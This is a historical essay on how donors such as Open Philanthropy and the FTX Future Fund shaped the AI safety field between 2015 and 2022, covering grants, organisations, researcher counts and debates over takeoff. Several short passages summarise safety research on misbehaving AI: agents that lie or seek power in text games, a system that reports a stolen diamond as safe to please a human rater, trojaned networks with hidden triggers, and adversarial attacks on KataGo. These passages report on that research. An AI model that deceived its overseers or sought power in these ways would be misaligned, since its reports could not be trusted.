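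Chris Maddison's career shows how a fellow could influence other students. When he received his award in 2018, he was a doctoral student at Oxford and a research scientist at DeepMind, where he had helped to found the Go-playing project AlphaGo. Two years later he was co-supervising Dami Choi, a new fellow at the University of Toronto. He could have passed on to her any interest in AI risk he had gained from the programme, but their research descriptions cover only general machine learning and are not evidence that he did.

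Some other fellows went on to build advanced AI, try to make it safer, or both. Aidan Gomez, who was working on scaling neural networks towards trillions of parameters, co-founded the language-model company Cohere in 2019, the year of his award. Perez joined the AI company Anthropic and did safety research there. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks, from the 2020 class, co-founded the Center for AI Safety, and Adam Gleave, from the 2022 class, co-founded FAR AI, both safety nonprofits. These are some of the best-known careers, so they are not a fair sample of all 41 fellows.

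### What the programme could have changed

The fellowship probably brought few people into machine learning. Every fellow was already in a doctoral programme or about to start one. At least nine had worked or trained at the AI laboratory of a large technology company, such as Google or Facebook. Bergal also invited students who already had funding, which suggests that the fellowship was not mainly intended to make more doctorates possible.

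The money more plausibly affected what some fellows worked on. A student who depends on a professor's grant usually has to do the research the grant covers. A fellow with an independent income could refuse a project or spend a year on a risky idea. This freedom would have mattered most to students early in their degrees whose supervisors had no interest in safety.

At least nine fellows had a supervisor whom Open Philanthropy also supported. These supervisors included Liang, Russell, Dragan, Steinhardt and Krueger. Hendrycks, a student of Steinhardt, was already trying to measure how well AI systems matched human values when he won his award. Three members of the 2022 class had worked or interned at Russell's centre in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy might deserve some credit for these students' choice of subject, but much of it would be for its laboratory grants rather than the fellowship. Gleave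 was in his fifth year and had already done substantial research on learning human values, so the money came too late to explain his choice.

Five fellows were funded jointly with the Future of Life Institute. They had also won the institute's own fellowship, so it would probably have paid for them in full if Open Philanthropy had contributed nothing. In effect, Open Philanthropy freed the institute's money for other students or projects. Without those five, the safety column falls from 15 of 41 fellows to 10 of 36.

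Contact with the safety community may have been the programme's most distinctive contribution. A student working on fairness or the theory of neural networks might never have discussed catastrophic risk with anyone who took it seriously. Regular meetings could have given fellows that opportunity, helped them find collaborators, or made it seem normal for a promising young researcher to worry about advanced AI. These effects might not appear in a list of publications, but a fellow who became more sympathetic to safety research while working at a company could still influence that company's decisions.

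The fellowship's effect on whether students went into safety research is hard to measure because Open Philanthropy chose fellows partly for their interest in AI's long-term effects. Fellows should therefore have been more likely than other doctoral students to enter the field even if the programme had no effect. The fairest comparison would be with applicants who only just missed selection. If fellows moved into safety much more often than these applicants did, the programme probably made a difference.

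### Evaluation and the end of the programme

Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published such a comparison or any other evaluation of the fellowship. Dewey had said in 2017 that the funder wanted to track the field's growth to learn which kinds of support were working. In *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, Karnofsky reported that staff had completed an internal review of their AI grants and might publish a summary. That review was too early to cover the fellowship, because Open Philanthropy announced the first class in May 2018. He planned to put significant effort into more reviews that year, but most grants took several years to have a noticeable effect. Open Philanthropy had already called the results of the 2015 grant competition "somewhat difficult to assess", because the competition's main purpose was to help the field grow.

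Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists no class after 2022, and the funder does not seem to have explained why. It continued to support individuals through other programmes. It invited people at any career stage to apply for its *Career Development and Transition Funding*, and was especially interested in those who wanted to reduce risks from AI or biological catastrophes. Its *Century Fellowship* kept some of the AI fellowship's broad mandate, since staff assessed the applicant more than the proposed activities. But the Century Fellowship was for people who wanted to improve the long-term future in general, and applicants could propose to start an organisation or lead a student group as well as do technical research.

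## Machine-learning nonprofits and the FTX Future Fund

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit and was trying to build advanced AI. This was Open Philanthropy's largest early grant in AI. From 2021 it also funded new nonprofits that ran their own safety experiments, and in 2022 the FTX Future Fund briefly became a second large donor.

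### The OpenAI grant

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership in response. Under the terms in Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), OpenAI would receive $10 million a year in general support. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research "to the extent that there is promising work to be done".

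The staff expected the partnership to do more good than the money. They wanted to be close to a laboratory that was openly working toward transformative AI, advancing the state of the art and employing top researchers, and they thought OpenAI and DeepMind best fit that description. If transformative AI came within twenty years, OpenAI seemed fairly likely to have far more influence over the outcome than any group working only on reducing risk. They also found it very hard to plan ten or more years ahead, and preferred being able to react to events over betting on one line of research.

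Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Its technical advisers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were by then researchers at OpenAI, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy's staff had relied largely on their technical advisers to identify the leading laboratories, so that judgement was not independent of OpenAI. They also consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories.

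Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, counted the OpenAI grant as larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI compared with the endorsement of a safety-minded funder. The value of the board seat is hard to judge because it is generally difficult to establish what difference one director made, as a commenter pointed out in the forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*.

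Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on making AI more capable, so the $30 million should not be counted as funding for empirical safety research. But the grant shows what kind of organisation Open Philanthropy wanted to influence. It also rules out one explanation for the small first grant to MIRI, that Open Philanthropy was unwilling to spend heavily on AI so early.

### Four nonprofits that ran experiments

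Redwood Research started in Berkeley in 2021. Open Philanthropy gave it about $9.4 million that year and $10.7 million in 2022, together more than it had given MIRI in general support from 2016 to 2020. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's founders, had worked at MIRI. Redwood hired many software engineers and recent graduates, few of whom had much experience in machine-learning research, and they learned much of the subject on the job. Open Philanthropy was thus funding experimental work without requiring the academic background that its fellowship did.

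Redwood's first large project tested whether adversarial training could make a language model very reliable. One model wrote continuations of stories, and a second model, the classifier, was meant to reject any in which somebody got hurt. Contractors searched for injuries that the classifier missed, and the researchers added these to its training data. Afterwards the contractors needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with a software tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it.

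Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that Open Philanthropy first funded in 2018, began with experiments testing whether people could supervise work too difficult for any one of them by dividing it into small pieces. The idea was close to Christiano's proposal for combining many AI systems that imitate humans. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, had a doctorate in cognitive science, and its staff included engineers and people who designed studies of human reasoning.

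In one study, Ought's researchers wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews and showed each participant only one step of an argument, without the review. Participants caught some false claims by spotting an implausible step, but they often disagreed about which steps were valid, and the researchers considered the method brittle even for short arguments. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models. A $5 million regrant from the FTX Future Fund supported Elicit as a way to study "process-based" systems, in which people check both the answer and how the system reached it.

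Two former Open Phil AI Fellows led the other new groups. Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety received $5.16 million from Open Philanthropy in November 2022. The center drew mainly on machine-learning researchers and students, but it also set up a fellowship for philosophers, who worked on conceptual questions in 2023. An early experimental project, published that year, placed AI agents in 134 text adventure games and measured how often they lied, harmed others or sought power. Agents trained to maximise their score behaved worse, though steering them could reduce the harm.

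Adam Gleave's FAR AI employed machine-learning researchers and engineers. Its best-known early project attacked KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The researchers trained a second program solely to beat it. By the final version of the study, this adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into strange mistakes, although human amateurs could beat the adversary. This is better evidence for robustness research than the work on handwritten digits because the study found the same weakness in a superhuman system.

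FAR AI received larger grants later, including $460,000 in general support from Open Philanthropy in July 2023. It also became a funder. Its page *Grantmaking* describes a programme for academics and independent researchers, funded by $12 million from Open Philanthropy.

### Training programmes

Donors also paid for short courses that accepted people with no safety experience. The Machine Learning Safety Scholars programme, which the Center for AI Safety ran in summer 2022, offered up to 100 students nine weeks of teaching in machine learning, deep learning and technical safety. The FTX Future Fund provided up to $490,000 for it, or about $4,900 per student if every place was filled. Redwood ran a boot camp in which participants wrote neural networks from scratch. Both programmes mostly taught people how to build and test machine-learning systems.

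Other programmes were open to theorists. AI Safety Camp, which received $290,000 from the FTX Future Fund, put newcomers in small teams to work on experimental or conceptual projects. SERI MATS paired each participant with an established researcher. Its mentors in 2022 included Evan Hubinger of MIRI and John Wentworth, an independent theorist, so a participant could spend the whole programme on conceptual work. ARM Fund's *Grants* lists $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for SERI MATS's second training round.

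Courses in experimental research were easier to expand because a teacher can set programming exercises for 100 students and check whether the code runs. Programmes in conceptual research relied more on a few mentors' time. This difference would have raised the share of experimentalists among newcomers even if donors had no preference.

### How the FTX Future Fund worked

The FTX Future Fund launched in late February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and perhaps $1 billion, in its first year, as Fortune (2022) reported. Nick Beckstead, chief executive of the FTX Foundation, had co-written Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals and led its review of MIRI. According to EA Forum's *Future Fund*, he ran the fund with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, the philosopher William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan.

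The FTX Future Fund used its first year to test ways of giving money away. One was an open call, in which anyone could apply within three weeks. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69. The staff were disappointed because the call took much of their time and attracted fewer founders of new projects than they had hoped (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Future Fund June 2022 Update*).

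The Future Fund's staff were most excited about regranting. The fund began with 20 regrantors and expanded to more than 100 in April, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars each. Regrantors recommended promising people, and the staff screened each recommendation for possible harm and conflicts of interest, normally approving it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grants, based partly on whether it later chose to support the same projects. By June, more than half of the regrantors had made no grants, while a few had spent their whole budgets and received more.

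The fund's speed sometimes affected careers. One regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and recommended paying him to work on biosecurity. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. An annual fellowship would have been too slow. But a three-day review left the staff little time to examine a research plan, so the regrantors' contacts and tastes mattered more.

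The totals up to June were:

| Method | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | about $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff choices | 25 | $73 million | 1 | about $4 million |
| All | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

The staff row for AI is the total minus the other two rows, so its amount is approximate. AI accounted for 29% of the grants but only 15% of the money. Effective altruism organisations received $34 million, and work on biological risks and recovery from catastrophes received $30 million. Regrantors chose nearly four-fifths of the AI grants, so any preferences Beckstead brought from Open Philanthropy influenced these grants less than his position suggests.

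### What kind of AI work the fund chose

*FTX grants*, a copy of the fund's public list from July 2022, describes 112 grants and investments. Thirty were mainly for AI safety or for explaining risks from AI, excluding policy work and grants that also covered other causes, such as biosecurity. In the table below, a grant counts as empirical if its description involves building, training or testing AI systems, or includes money for computing. It counts as conceptual if its description involves theory, argument or modelling of the risks. Teaching, surveys and grants described only as "AI safety" research go in the last category.

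| Recipient | Grants | Empirical | Conceptual | Other or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University researchers | 7 | $2,060,000 | $1,880,000 | $100,000 |
| Nonprofits and training programmes | 8 | $5,000,000 | $200,000 | $1,385,000 |
| Prizes and contests | 6 | $485,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Individuals and small teams | 9 | $88,600 | $572,000 | $244,000 |
| Total | 30 | $7,633,600 | $2,752,000 | $1,769,000 |

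Empirical work received 63% of the money and conceptual work 23%, but the whole difference comes from the $5 million that went to Ought. Excluding that money, conceptual work received slightly more, at $2.75 million against $2.63 million. The split is therefore weak evidence of a general preference for experiments, since it reflects one regrantor's enthusiasm for one organisation.

The largest university grant was $1.5 million for Lionel Levine to work on alignment theory with students and collaborators in Cornell's mathematics department. The largest empirical grant to a university was $800,000 for Anca Dragan at Berkeley to develop algorithms that learn the values underlying people's choices. Sergey Levine, also at Berkeley, received $600,000 to study whether language models combined with reinforcement learning could deceive or persuade people. Open Philanthropy already supported both Berkeley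 researchers, so the fund was partly adding money to established laboratories.

The list also includes $200,000 for a mathematician to work with Vanessa Kosoy on agent foundations, a subject that Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals excluded.

The list includes fewer than half as many AI grants as the fund had made by June, and many of the missing ones were small. For example, the fund had made more than twenty grants of $3,000 to $20,000 for university students to do summer research and study, mostly on AI safety. Even when the list names a recipient, it often gives little detail about their research methods. The description of Thomas Kwa's $37,500 grant mentions only three months of research on AI safety. If most of the small grants went to one kind of research, that kind's share of the people funded could be quite different from its share of the money.

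### Prizes

Four of the six prizes and contests on the list were for experiments. The largest was a $250,000 contest to find tasks on which bigger language models do worse than smaller ones. Models usually improve as they grow, so exceptions might be early signs of problems that would get worse in larger systems. Ethan Perez, another former Open Phil AI Fellow, helped run the contest, and its organisers published eleven such tasks. In another contest, entrants had to tell ordinary neural networks from networks with a hidden "trojan", which changes a network's behaviour only when a particular trigger is present.

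In September 2022 the fund announced a much larger prize, the AI Worldview Prize, which offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that changed the fund's own probability estimates. Its staff gave a 20% chance that artificial general intelligence, or AI able to do nearly all human intellectual work, would exist by 2043, and a 60% chance that it would exist by 2100. If it arrived by 2070, they gave a 15% chance that people would lose control of it and humanity would go extinct or permanently lose most of its potential. Entrants could argue that any of these figures was too high or too low.

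Philosophers and forecasters could win the prize as readily as programmers, and so could both sceptics and people who were more worried than the fund. The prize questions did not directly cover takeoff, though entrants could use their views on it to argue about the danger. The fund collapsed before the December deadline. Open Philanthropy held a smaller contest on similar questions in 2023.

### The collapse

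FTX ran out of money in early November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. According to Longterm Wiki's *FTX Future Fund*, the fund's entire team had resigned the day before and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many grants it had promised.

It is unclear how much money recipients lost. The fund had reported $160 million in awards by 1 September, according to Fortune, but the EA Forum puts its total grants at around $100 million. Longterm Wiki counts all $160 million as lost commitments, which must be too high because the fund had paid some grants before the collapse.

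Recipients also worried that they might have to return the money. American bankruptcy law allows an estate to try to recover some payments made before a filing, and those made in the last 90 days are especially at risk. Staff at several AI organisations anonymously told the New York Times that they feared this. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, the newspaper counted more than $530 million that FTX and its executives had given or promised to over 70 AI groups. Of that, $500 million was an investment in the AI company Anthropic, and the remainder, about 6% of the total, was for the other groups.

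Some large payments do not appear on the public list. According to Longterm Wiki, FTX paid the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and the bankruptcy estate investigated the payment. The site also says the Alignment Research Center voluntarily returned $1.25 million because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The site's own checks mark both claims as unsupported. If the first is correct, the fund's published grants greatly understate its support for machine-learning researchers.

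Open Philanthropy replaced part of the lost funding. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX money, and it gave the Center for AI Safety $5.16 million in the month FTX collapsed. The Long-Term Future Fund also helped, with smaller grants. EA Funds' *April 2023* (2023) covers 327 grants from January 2022 to April 2023, worth $13.0 million in total and about $40,000 on average, though not all were for AI. Open Philanthropy provided about 40% of that fund's money in 2022. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, and its recipients included Redwood, Ought and FAR AI.

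### Whether nine months was long enough

The FTX Future Fund could have paid for a noticeable number of people, but not for long. Its $20 million for AI would have paid 100 researchers $100,000 a year for two years. The real number was much lower, because a quarter of the money went to Ought and other grants paid for prizes, computing, a survey and a book. The grants also had little time to affect who joined the field. A student who began learning about neural networks in June 2022 was unlikely to be an established safety researcher by December.

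Some recipients would have found support elsewhere. The staff had expected other donors to fund most of the best grants that the staff chose themselves. They thought regranting did better, because a majority of regrants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. This is evidence that the regrantors found new people, but it doesn't show how many of those people would have entered the field without a grant. Many already knew a regrantor who was interested in AI risk.

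Promises of money could have had a quicker effect than the grants. A donor that talked of spending $1 billion in a year made it look safer to leave a job, start an organisation or begin independent research, even for people who had received nothing. Those who joined the field because of this had good reason to leave when the money disappeared, so any growth the promises caused may have been short-lived.

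The fund probably did more to help people who were already interested move faster than to change the mix of researchers by itself. The larger change came from organisations such as Redwood, which Open Philanthropy funded before the Future Fund existed and which continued after the Future Fund failed.

### Theory with the same donors' money

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. Its main early problem, "eliciting latent knowledge", was conceptual. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a camera will record. A thief could replace the diamond with a picture of it, so the camera shows nothing wrong. When asked, the system might report that the diamond is safe, even though it has inferred otherwise, because a person watching the video would believe that.

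Training on human ratings doesn't solve this problem, since the rater would approve the false answer. Christiano's group looked for a training method that would produce honest answers even in the worst case. It worked mostly without running code, proposing methods and trying to invent a situation in which each would fail. In early 2022 it awarded $274,000 in prizes for other people's ideas. The FTX Future Fund separately gave $100,000 for a contest on the same problem for high-school and college students. The center later also did empirical work, testing language models for dangerous abilities.

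The same donors supported theorists through smaller grants and shared meeting places. ARM Fund lists $220,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for Alexander Turner, known for mathematical work on why many goals would lead an AI system to seek power. The FTX Future Fund gave $2 million to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the discussion site LessWrong and maintained an office for effective altruist organisations. Lightcone also runs the Alignment Forum, where engineers who entered the field to run experiments could read both Yudkowsky's arguments for an abrupt takeoff and Christiano's for a gradual one.

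## Who made up the field by 2022

In 2014 almost everyone in AI safety worked at MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. By 2022 most people in the field probably worked at organisations that studied machine-learning systems. The size of this shift depends on whom one includes in the field and whether one counts people, publications or dollars.

### Who counts as a member

Robustness researchers and company staff mostly come from machine learning, so including them makes the field look more experimental. Unpaid theorists who publish online rarely appear on staff pages, so a count of employees misses many of them.

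Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find no consensus on what makes a topic part of AI safety. They favour a broad definition that covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, including work on bias and privacy. But they show that people in the field often treat these topics as marginal and think of safety as being about catastrophic risks from future systems.

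The field looks much larger and more academic when counted broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project, found that safety research grew 315% between 2017 and 2022 but was still only 2% of AI research (DailyAI, *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*). *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. If 2% of them worked on safety, that would be about 1,700 to 2,100 people.

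Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel (2020) were much stricter in their bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI. They included a paper only if concern about transformative AI motivated it, and left out papers that researchers would probably have written anyway.

This rule excluded some of the people Open Philanthropy was paying to make AI safer. A commenter named Jacob, evidently Jacob Steinhardt, pointed out that the bibliography listed one robustness paper by Dan Hendrycks but omitted another from the same year with four times as many citations. The main difference was that the listed paper had co-authors at DeepMind, which Riedel and Deibel treated as a safety organisation. He also asked about work from Zico Kolter's group on verification, which means proving that a network will behave as required within stated limits. He thought the bibliography would have included similar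 work if a few people at MIRI had done it and attracted little academic interest.

Riedel added the papers but expected to drop them at the next review, along with most of DeepMind's work on the same topics. He said the bibliography was a side project and that he lacked the expertise to judge which technical papers were important.

### Counting people

The most detailed headcount dates from September 2022. Its compiler listed organisations, read their staff pages, asked people who worked there and counted the authors of their publications. Two people working half-time counted as one. The total was 277 technical researchers, who divide by employer as follows:

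| Employer | Researchers | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 81 | DeepMind (20), OpenAI (20), Anthropic (15) |
| Universities | 68 | Russell's Berkeley centre (25), Future of Humanity Institute (10) |
| Nonprofits | 48 | Redwood (12), MIRI (10), Center for AI Safety (10), FAR AI (10) |
| Other | 80 | Independent researchers, students and people in training programmes |
| Total | 277 | |

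The compiler got the range of 99 to 558 by adding up all the low guesses and then all the high ones. The "other" row is especially uncertain. After readers noticed that many Alignment Forum authors also worked at listed organisations, the compiler looked up each author by hand and arrived at 80 who worked at none of them.

The list records employers, not training or methods, so it gives only a rough idea of how many theorists there were. MIRI, the Alignment Research Center and the Future of Humanity Institute had 22 of the 197 people at named organisations, or 11%. Counting everyone at those three and everyone in the "other" row as theorists raises the share to 37% of the whole field. Theorists would then make up half of the field only if about a fifth of the remaining people also did conceptual work. The shift away from theory since 2014 was therefore probably large, though its exact size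 is unknown.

In 2025 the same compiler counted 645 technical researchers, 620 of them at organisations that were still active. Groups devoted to agent foundations or theoretical safety had 22 people, about 3% of the total. But the new list had no row for independent researchers, so it missed many theorists. It also listed the nonprofit Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40.

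The update suggests that the 2022 list missed some academics as well. Eight university groups that had started by 2022 but were not on the earlier list had 70 people in total in 2025. The largest was the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20. Leech noted in 2020 that this centre worked on many relevant topics without ever mentioning alignment, so whether it belongs on the list again depends on the definition used. A member of Russell's centre said its 2025 figure of 10 should have been about 18, and thought the method undercounted academics in general.

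Figures for earlier years are even rougher. Benjamin Todd of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours put the number of technical researchers at about 30 in 2017 and 100 in 2022. He later said these figures were off the top of his head and raised the 2022 figure to 300. The compiler of the 2022 list calculated growth of 28% a year, but only by assuming that each group had grown linearly from zero in its founding year.

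Leech tried to estimate how much academics outside the field contributed to AI safety. He guessed what share of academic AI research would help to make much more advanced systems safe, and assumed that this work was 80% less effective than explicit safety research. If 1% of 90,000 academics did relevant work, those 900 people would contribute as much as 180 dedicated safety researchers. If the share was 0.1%, the equivalent would be 18.

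Leech was confident that the academic contribution was notable but had little confidence in his specific estimates. A commenter named Buck, presumably Buck Shlegeris, thought dedicated researchers did about 70% of the valuable work, which implied a much larger discount. Either way, the model measures usefulness, so it can count a roboticist whose results later help with safety, even though that person has not joined the field and would not appear in a survey of its opinions.

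### Counting publications

Theorists were much more prominent in the field's writing than on its staff lists. In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) analysed articles from the Alignment Forum and an academic preprint server. They converted each title and abstract into numbers, so that similar texts had similar numbers, and used a program to sort the articles into five clusters. They chose the number of clusters themselves, and looked at who wrote most in each before naming it.

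| Cluster | Articles | Most frequent authors |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong, Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong, Steven Byrnes, Paul Christiano |
| Tool alignment | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Hendrycks, Evan Hubinger |
| Agent alignment | 567 | Sergey Levine, Pieter Abbeel, Anca Dragan |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo, Allan Dafoe, Gordon Worley |

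"Agent alignment" is about systems that act in an environment, such as robots, and "tool alignment" is about systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models. Kirchner and colleagues class both as applied research, and the work on foundations and values as theoretical. Excluding governance, 59% of the articles fall in the theoretical clusters.

That share exaggerates the number of theorists, because a few people wrote many of the articles. The names of the five most frequent authors appear 444 times on the 988 articles about foundations, but only 75 times on the 593 articles about tool alignment, which has its own top five. Forum posts are also usually shorter than papers, and articles in the same cluster can use quite different methods.

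Open Philanthropy had funded the three most productive authors in agent alignment and the top two in tool alignment, both applied areas of the field. Several were already productive when they got their grants, so this is weak evidence that the money made them productive.

Growth in publications is hard to measure too. Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 articles from 2017 and more than 400 from 2022, but some of that increase may reflect the opening of the Alignment Forum in 2018. Their first collection also missed many recent preprints, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research and used it to add 4,621 articles to the original 707. Given an alignment paper and another paper cited by alignment research, the program would score the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Many of the added articles may therefore be ordinary AI research.

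Riedel and Deibel found that safety organisations' technical papers fell from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Papers from everyone else rose from 19 to 32, and technical posts on the web rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the drop and warned against drawing strong conclusions. Paper counts are especially misleading for MIRI, which by then kept its research private by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 publications in the bibliography were papers it had first released years earlier.

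### Open Philanthropy's grants by type of recipient

The table combines Open Philanthropy's main technical safety grants from 2015 to 2022. It includes some late awards, such as $562,128 over two years for David Bau's work at Northeastern University on interpreting language models.

| Recipient | Amount | Main kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| University researchers outside Russell's centre | $32.1 million | Experimental |
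| OpenAI | $30.0 million | Mostly building more capable AI |
| Redwood, Center for AI Safety and FAR AI | $26.4 million | Experimental |
| Russell's Berkeley centre | $17.5 million | Both |
| MIRI | $14.8 million | Conceptual, with more engineering from 2017 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship | $8.7 million | Machine-learning research |
| SERI MATS training programme | $5.1 million | Both |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.5 million | Mostly conceptual |
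| Future of Life Institute competition | $1.2 million | Both |
| Total | $137.3 million | |

The table leaves out Ought, small grants to individuals and a $2 million grant of uncertain date to Bengio's institute. It also leaves out $13.3 million that MIT received in March 2022 to study trends in AI and their effects, because that work is not technical safety research. Including the MIT grant would raise the first row by about two-fifths.

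Without OpenAI, the total is about $107 million. The three experimental nonprofits, the fellowship and university researchers outside Russell's centre received 63% of that, while MIRI and the Alignment Research Center received 15%. Counting Russell's centre as experimental raises the experimental share to 79%, while counting it as conceptual raises the conceptual share to 31%. If OpenAI is included and both it and the centre count as experimental, the shares are 84% experimental and 12% conceptual. Experimental work received at least about twice as much as conceptual work under all of these assumptions.

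But this was not true throughout the period. Up to February 2020, again excluding OpenAI, MIRI had received about 45% of the money in the table. From then to the end of 2022, the Alignment Research Center was the only mainly conceptual organisation in the table to receive a new grant, and it got 2% of the money. Theorists on the SERI MATS programme also benefited. This change doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in theory, because MIRI had large gifts from other donors and was short of promising plans. The funder's AI budget was also growing. *Open Philanthropy's AI grants* estimates that the annual total, which covers more than technical research, rose by about $9 million a year on average.

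MIRI received $14.8 million in total, while all five fellowship classes cost $8.7 million. MIRI's total includes $1.46 million of its 2020 grant that came from other donors. But the fellowship supported 41 people, while MIRI had about ten researchers in 2022.

Counting people instead of dollars also makes a large difference for the university grants. At $100,000 per student per year, $32.1 million would pay for about 320 years of student research. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015 and had seven research fellows at the end of 2016, or roughly $236,000 a year per fellow. At that rate, the grants to MIRI would pay for about 63 years of research. The universities received about twice as much money as MIRI but could support about five times as much research time.

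Not all of that time went to safety. For example, only 15 of the 41 fellows described research on safety or human values when they won their awards. A stricter count of members would therefore reduce the number of experimentalists far more than the number of theorists.

### Newcomers, departures and changes of method

The mix of researchers could have changed because new people arrived, theorists left, or theorists began doing experiments. The evidence is strongest for new arrivals. If Todd's figure of about 30 for 2017 is roughly right, about nine-tenths of the 277 people in the 2022 headcount must have joined since then. About three-quarters of those at named organisations worked in groups founded at the end of 2015 or later. Some of these people had moved from older groups, so an organisation's age is only a rough guide to when its staff joined the field.

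There is little sign that theorists left in large numbers before 2023. MIRI's research staff was slightly larger in 2022 than in 2016. According to the 2025 headcount, the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's technical research both ended in 2024, too late to explain the field's makeup in 2022.

Some theorists did change what they worked on. Leech reported that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had been on its machine-learning agenda. Shlegeris moved from MIRI to experimental work at Redwood. Kirchner and colleagues found that Hubinger, who was still at MIRI, was among the most frequent authors on tool alignment, though one can write about machine-learning systems without running experiments. Christiano moved toward theory when he left OpenAI to found the Alignment Research Center.

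The field had so few theorists in 2016 that perhaps only a dozen or two could have changed their methods. That could have mattered a good deal in a field of 30 people, but it can explain only a small part of the change in a field of nearly 300, so most of the change must have come from newcomers. This doesn't show how many of those newcomers Open Philanthropy brought in, since 55 of the researchers in the 2022 headcount were at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic alone.

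### How much of the field was academic

Despite the university grants, most safety researchers worked outside academia. University groups accounted for a quarter of the people in the 2022 headcount, and about a third of those with a named employer. In 2020, Leech guessed that perhaps a third of dedicated safety research took place at universities.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety research has increasingly moved to AI companies and to nonprofits that have more money and move faster than universities. Training the largest models costs far more than a university lab can afford, and many researchers believe they need a company job to study the best systems. Journals and conferences are also too slow for people who expect very capable AI within a few years. David Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics had considered alignment "very fringe".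 Transformer's own main funder is Open Philanthropy, now under a new name.

The lack of computing power explains less about the years before 2022. Transformer notes that less than a decade ago a university could still afford to train a language model. The small number of interested professors probably mattered more. In the discussion of Leech's estimate, Buck said most academic safety researchers seemed to have supervisors without much insight into long-term alignment. These students had a good reason to finish their degrees and look for colleagues elsewhere.

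Some people in the field regretted how little it used universities. *The role of academia in AI safety* argues that writing papers forces researchers to make vague problems concrete and gets them quick feedback, and that independent research should be the exception. *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* later suggested that an academic career in alignment had become easier.

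The former fellows Hendrycks, Gleave and Perez would appear in the 2022 headcount under nonprofits or companies, although academic grants had paid for part of their training. The number of academics in the field may therefore understate how much the university grants changed its members' training.

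## What researchers believed about takeoff, 2015–2022

Nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers in 2015 about takeoff. The best evidence of their views is what they wrote and read at the time, most of which described an abrupt takeoff.

### The abrupt scenario and an early dissent

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was the standard account. He thought a takeoff lasting minutes to years was more likely than one lasting decades, and that a single project might get far enough ahead to shape the whole future. He based this on a simple relationship:

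rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply the effort, but once the system makes most of its own improvements, each one adds to the effort behind the next.

If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, the outcome depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves each time intelligence doubles, growth accelerates so sharply that the formula gives infinite intelligence at a definite date. If recalcitrance doubles each time intelligence doubles, the two effects cancel and intelligence rises by the same amount every year. Self-improvement therefore doesn't guarantee an abrupt takeoff. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*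 (2026) counts all these cases as recursive self-improvement, including those where the gains soon taper off.

The statistician I. J. Good had described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky made the idea central to MIRI's view of the danger. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed with him in a long debate in 2008. Hanson expected AI to consist of many parts that many teams improved separately, so no single project would leave the others far behind. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers this less likely now, because machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, and describes Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side. But Christiano was more willing than Hanson to accept that general intelligence would be a very big deal, according to *What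 just happened?*

The view that takeoff would be abrupt was still common in February 2018, when Christiano published his case for a gradual takeoff and wrote that many people in the AI safety community strongly disagreed with him. This was only his impression, but he had worked with both theorists and experimentalists.
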